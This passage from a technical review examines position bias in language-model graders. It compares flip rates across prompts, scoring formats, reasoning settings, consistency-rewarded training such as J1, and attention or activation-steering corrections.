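| Shuffle the samples mentally | 6.8% | 12.6% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| Assess each sample, then compare | 8.4% | 11.6% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Short instructions | 11.6% | 6.8% | 5.8% | 23.2% |
| Look for faults | 8.9% | 18.9% | 20.5% | 20.0% |

The short prompt gave the lowest flip rate for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 and the highest for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. With 190 pairs per test, a difference of a few percentage points could be chance, but Kimi K2 flipped on 11 pairs with one prompt and 39 with another. An evaluator therefore has to test the wording on the grader that will use it, and again after changing the grader.

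### Scoring each answer alone

Scoring answers one at a time removes the order of the candidates and needs only one call per answer. The main risk is that the grader will give the same score to two answers it could have told apart side by side.

*J1* allows a fair comparison because it trained both kinds of grader on the same pairs. To train the kind that scores each response alone, the researchers split each pair, had the model score each response from 0 to 10, and rewarded it when the better response got the higher score. On the PPE Correctness benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B gave both responses the same score in 25.1% of pairs before training and 9.4% after. Averaging the scores from many runs reduced ties further, but 32 runs took about 32 times as much computation as one.

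Most of the apparent loss of accuracy from scoring answers separately comes from ties. If a coin toss settled every tie, the trained 8B model would be right on about 58.5% of the PPE pairs, compared with 58.8% for the pairwise version in a single order. For the 70B model, the figures would be 71.9% and 72.6%. In *Tampered ML*, by contrast, scoring designs separately lowered accuracy by 4 to 19 points. The difference probably comes from the material. A grader can check a mathematical answer without seeing another one, but a flaw that changes 2% of a long research design is much easier to notice beside the original.

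Ties do more harm when the scores are rewards for training another model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives an example in which six of eight responses to a question score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied, so the model can't learn from the rewards which of the six best responses to prefer. If all eight responses tie, the model learns nothing from that question.

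Developers can also train one grader both to score answers alone and to compare them. The later version of *J1* includes a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way, which outperforms OpenAI's o3 on some benchmarks. A developer could use such a model to score every answer separately, then compare only the tied answers, in both orders. Order effects would then matter only for those ties, though they are also strongest when answers are close.

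### Reasoning before the verdict

Many developers have the grader write out its reasoning before it chooses. In Li and colleagues' tests, long reasoning nearly removed position effects on questions with a right answer. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested graders directly in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using small Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. The table shows how accurate the largest model (4 billion parameters) was, and how consistent it was when the order was swapped.

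| Type of pair | Accuracy: off | Accuracy: on | Consistency: off | Consistency: on | Computing with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 1.5 times |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 80.0% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 96.4% | 2.5 times |

Reasoning was an efficient way to improve accuracy here. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead took about eight times the original computing and gave less than half the gain. Reasoning also raised consistency by 20 points on reasoning problems, where a grader can work out which answer is right, but by only 7 points on difficult chat, where the differences are often subtle. The grader still picked a different winner on a fifth of the difficult chat pairs when the answers were swapped. Some of those changes may be random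 variation, since the grader ran at a temperature above 0 both with and without reasoning.

Reasoning can also make position bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on economic choices that have no right answer, because they depend on attitudes such as aversion to risk. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a larger bias in the opposite direction. Reasoning also generally made the choices more predictable, so part of the increase may have occurred because every influence on the choice became stronger. The paper suggests that the models' explanations may rationalise a preference for a position instead of correcting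 it.

Reasoning has mixed effects in larger models too. In the pairwiseLLM tests, it lowered the average flip rate over the five prompts by one or two points for each of three Claude 4.5 models. For GPT-5.1 it raised the rate from 12.1% to 16.1%, even though OpenAI's reasoning setting was low. With the prompt that asks for faults, GPT-5.1 flipped on 40 of the 190 pairs, and in 39 of those it chose the second sample both times, which is too one-sided to be explained by greater randomness.

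More reasoning doesn't reliably make a grader less sensitive to order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, using a statistic that is higher when the grader's choices are spread less evenly across the lines of the rubric. The statistic fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

### Reasoning when the candidates are almost equal

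These results bear on GPT-5.4, which had a 66% flip rate in LechMazur's benchmark at a high reasoning setting. Perhaps the two stories in each pair were so similar that reasoning could reveal little difference between them. In the earlier example of a bonus for first place, if reasoning halved the bonus from 0.4 points to 0.2, the flip rate would fall from 40% to 20% when the true differences are spread evenly between −1 and 1, but only from 100% to 67% when they are spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. GPT-5.4 could therefore flip on two-thirds of pairs of nearly equal stories even if reasoning had greatly reduced its bias.

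But the same flip rate could arise if reasoning had no effect or made the bias worse. Only a comparison of the same model at several settings, on the same stories, could distinguish these possibilities. GPT-5.1's results don't settle the question. Nearly all of its 40 flips could have involved close pairs, since 37 of the 190 pairs were within two places of each other in the guide's quality ranking. So although its samples ranged from a few clumsy sentences to polished paragraphs, that range doesn't rule out close pairs as the explanation.

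The good results on exam questions may be partly because few of the questions are hard for the models. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tests models from four companies with the answers to exam questions in every possible order. Its title refers to the way high scores can hide position bias. Suppose a model answers 960 of 1,000 questions correctly in any order and always picks the first option on the other 40. It scores 100% when the right answer comes first and 96% when it comes anywhere else. The gap is only 4 points, even though position decides the model's answer to every hard question. A grader choosing between two good essays may face hard choices much more often.

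None of these experiments varies reasoning and the quality gap between answers independently. Jayarao and colleagues come closest, but their categories differ in subject as well as difficulty. A better experiment would start with good answers, make copies with one, two or four planted errors, and have the same grader compare them at several levels of effort, with repeated runs in both orders. It should also include pairs with no planted errors, where one answer is a rewording of the other. If the grader flips because the answers are close in quality, more effort should reduce the flips as the number of errors grows. If the grader uses reasoning to justify a preference for one position, more effort should make it choose that position more often when comparing reworded copies.

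### Rewarding verdicts that survive a swap

Training can target order directly. *J1* used reinforcement learning to train a grader that reasoned about each pair of responses in both orders. The training set had 22,000 pairs in which the better response was known. For 5,000 mathematics questions, the worse response had a wrong answer. For 17,000 requests from users, a model wrote the worse response by answering a distorted version of the request.

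In the basic version, the grader received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. In the version meant to improve consistency, it received 1 only if it was correct in both orders, so it had more to gain from improving in its weaker order. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time when the better response comes first and 30% when it comes second. If the verdicts are independent, it is right in both orders 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3). Raising the 30% to 40% would increase that to 36%, while raising the 90% to 100% would increase it only to 30%. The basic reward would rise by the same amount in either case.

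The table shows how each kind of training affected the 8B model's results on PPE Correctness. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies. EvalPlanner is an earlier grader trained on the same pairs by a different method.

| Grader | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in one only | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
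| J1, one random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| J1, both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| J1, both orders and joint reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |
| EvalPlanner-8B | 52.7% | 37.3% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Showing the grader both orders made almost no difference by itself. The joint reward reduced flips from 36.8% of pairs to 28.7% by the paper's own count. That count is slightly lower than the table implies, perhaps because the grader sometimes gave no clear verdict. Average accuracy did not rise. The share of pairs that the grader got right in only one order fell by 10.6 points, and slightly more than half of that drop went to pairs it now got wrong in both orders.

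A grader can therefore become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that a grader's accuracy on a pair that flips is always 50%, because one verdict is right and the other is wrong. Making the verdict consistent improves accuracy only if the grader picks the better answer on those pairs more than half the time. EvalPlanner, for example, flips less often than any J1 version in the table but is the least accurate of the trained graders.

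Consistent mistakes are also harder to detect. An evaluator who swaps the answers can see when a grader's verdict flips, but the swap won't reveal an error if the grader is wrong in both orders. The joint reward did raise average accuracy on JudgeBench from 57.3% to 58.5%, but that benchmark has only 350 pairs, so the gain is about four pairs.

Several projects have developed the idea further. *MJ1* (2026) applies it to graders that compare images as well as text, rewarding correct verdicts, consistent verdicts and a readable format. During training, it generates 32 outputs for each example and adds a version of each with the responses swapped, for 64 in all. The swaps add no computation when the finished grader is used. *FairJudge* (2026) trains graders by rewarding verdicts that stay the same across different ways of evaluating an answer, and is also meant to make them ignore differences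 in length and formatting.

The method of Liang and colleagues, described earlier, needs no known answers. It improved as the grader sampled more lines of reasoning per pair, and a 4B model eventually matched an 8B one. The risk of learning consistent mistakes is greater than in J1, because the grader trains on its own consistent verdicts. The small gain on JudgeBench suggests that the training helped on balance.

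### Changing how the model reads

Wang, Zhang and colleagues based a remedy on their proof about the causal mask and position encoding. Their method allows attention between candidates in both directions, and it uses the model's own attention to order the candidates by content instead of by their place in the prompt. The grader then gives the same verdict when the candidates are swapped, without retraining.

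That guarantee is stronger than any that prompts or training can provide, but it covers only consistency. A grader that makes a mistake in one order will make the same mistake in the other. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which rules out most commercial graders, and it makes the model read in a way it wasn't trained to.

A less drastic method corrects for the attention a passage receives because of its position. Li and colleagues cite *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method of this kind for helping models use long inputs. The method treats attention as the sum of a part due to content and a part due to position. Suppose the first of two answers receives 50 units of attention and the second 30. If meaningless text receives 35 units in the first position and 10 in the second, subtracting those amounts leaves 15 units due to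 content for the first answer and 20 for the second.

Evening out attention should help a model that overlooks relevant text, but it is less certain to help a grader. Phi-4-mini mostly chose early passages even though it gave more attention to late ones, so evening out its attention could have strengthened its preference for early ones.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, changed a model's internal representations instead. When they gave models several conflicting pieces of evidence, the first had the most influence on the response. On questions about people or things that share a name, the first of about three pieces accounted for 69% of the influence on Llama-3.1-8B. Shuffling the evidence didn't help, because whichever piece was then first dominated.

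To correct this, they ran the model on each piece of evidence alone and averaged the resulting representations, which gave a midpoint that doesn't depend on order. They then ran it on all the evidence together and measured the difference between its representation and the midpoint. Averaging this difference over a fifth of the data gave one fixed direction for each layer. During later responses, they shifted the model's representations slightly in that direction at every token. This method, called activation steering, requires no labels or retraining.

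The table compares the effect on accuracy with that of an existing steering method that makes a model rely more on everything in its prompt.

| Model and type of conflict | No steering | Rely more on the prompt | Steer towards the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, faulty inference | 24.8% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misinformation | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, outdated facts | 19.5% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
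| GPT-OSS-20B, faulty inference | 35.7% | 42.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, misinformation | 51.8% | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, outdated facts | 63.2% | 65.5% | 64.1% |

Yang and colleagues take these gains as evidence that a bias in the model's representations causes the problem. The comparison suggests a more modest conclusion, because for Llama, relying more on the prompt gave about three-quarters of the improvement without any correction for position. With steering, the share of the model's claims that the evidence supported also fell by 1.3 to 4.7 points on these tasks.

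A grader would be harder to correct. One fixed direction, like a constant order term in a statistical model, couldn't correct a grader like GPT-4o-mini, whose preferred position changes with the quality of the candidates.

A model's internal activity can also be useful when left unchanged. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained a simple classifier to predict, from a grader's internal activity while it judged a pair in one order, whether the verdict would change in the other order. For all four graders tested, the classifier's predictions were better than those made without internal activity. An evaluator who could rely on such a classifier would need a second call only for pairs whose verdict seemed likely to change.

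### Remedies that memory would suggest

Some of these remedies would follow from a theory based on human memory. Scoring each answer separately leaves no list to remember, and written reasoning could act like notes, keeping the first answer available while the grader considers the second. But if written reasoning helped mainly by preventing forgetting, it should help most when the answers are long. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, it helped most where the grader could check the answers, and it made the bias worse in the economic choices. The reasoning J1 learned also looks more like checking than remembering. Its graders set out criteria, wrote their own reference answers and re-examined whether each response was correct.

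Consistency training doesn't depend on a theory of memory or attention, because it treats any verdict that changes with the order as an error. The methods that remove the fixed reading order, correct attention or steer representations all came from studying how language models work. Free-recall research would not have suggested them, because they involve changes, such as removing a causal mask, that researchers can't make to a person.

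Both approaches would suggest repeating the candidates, but for different reasons. Rehearsal helps people remember, while in a model with a causal mask, a second copy of the first answer can draw on the second answer. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the order ABAB with AABB. Both show each answer twice, but only ABAB puts a copy of A after B. Both orders should reduce position bias somewhat if repetition helps by strengthening memory, but only ABAB should if it helps by getting around the mask.
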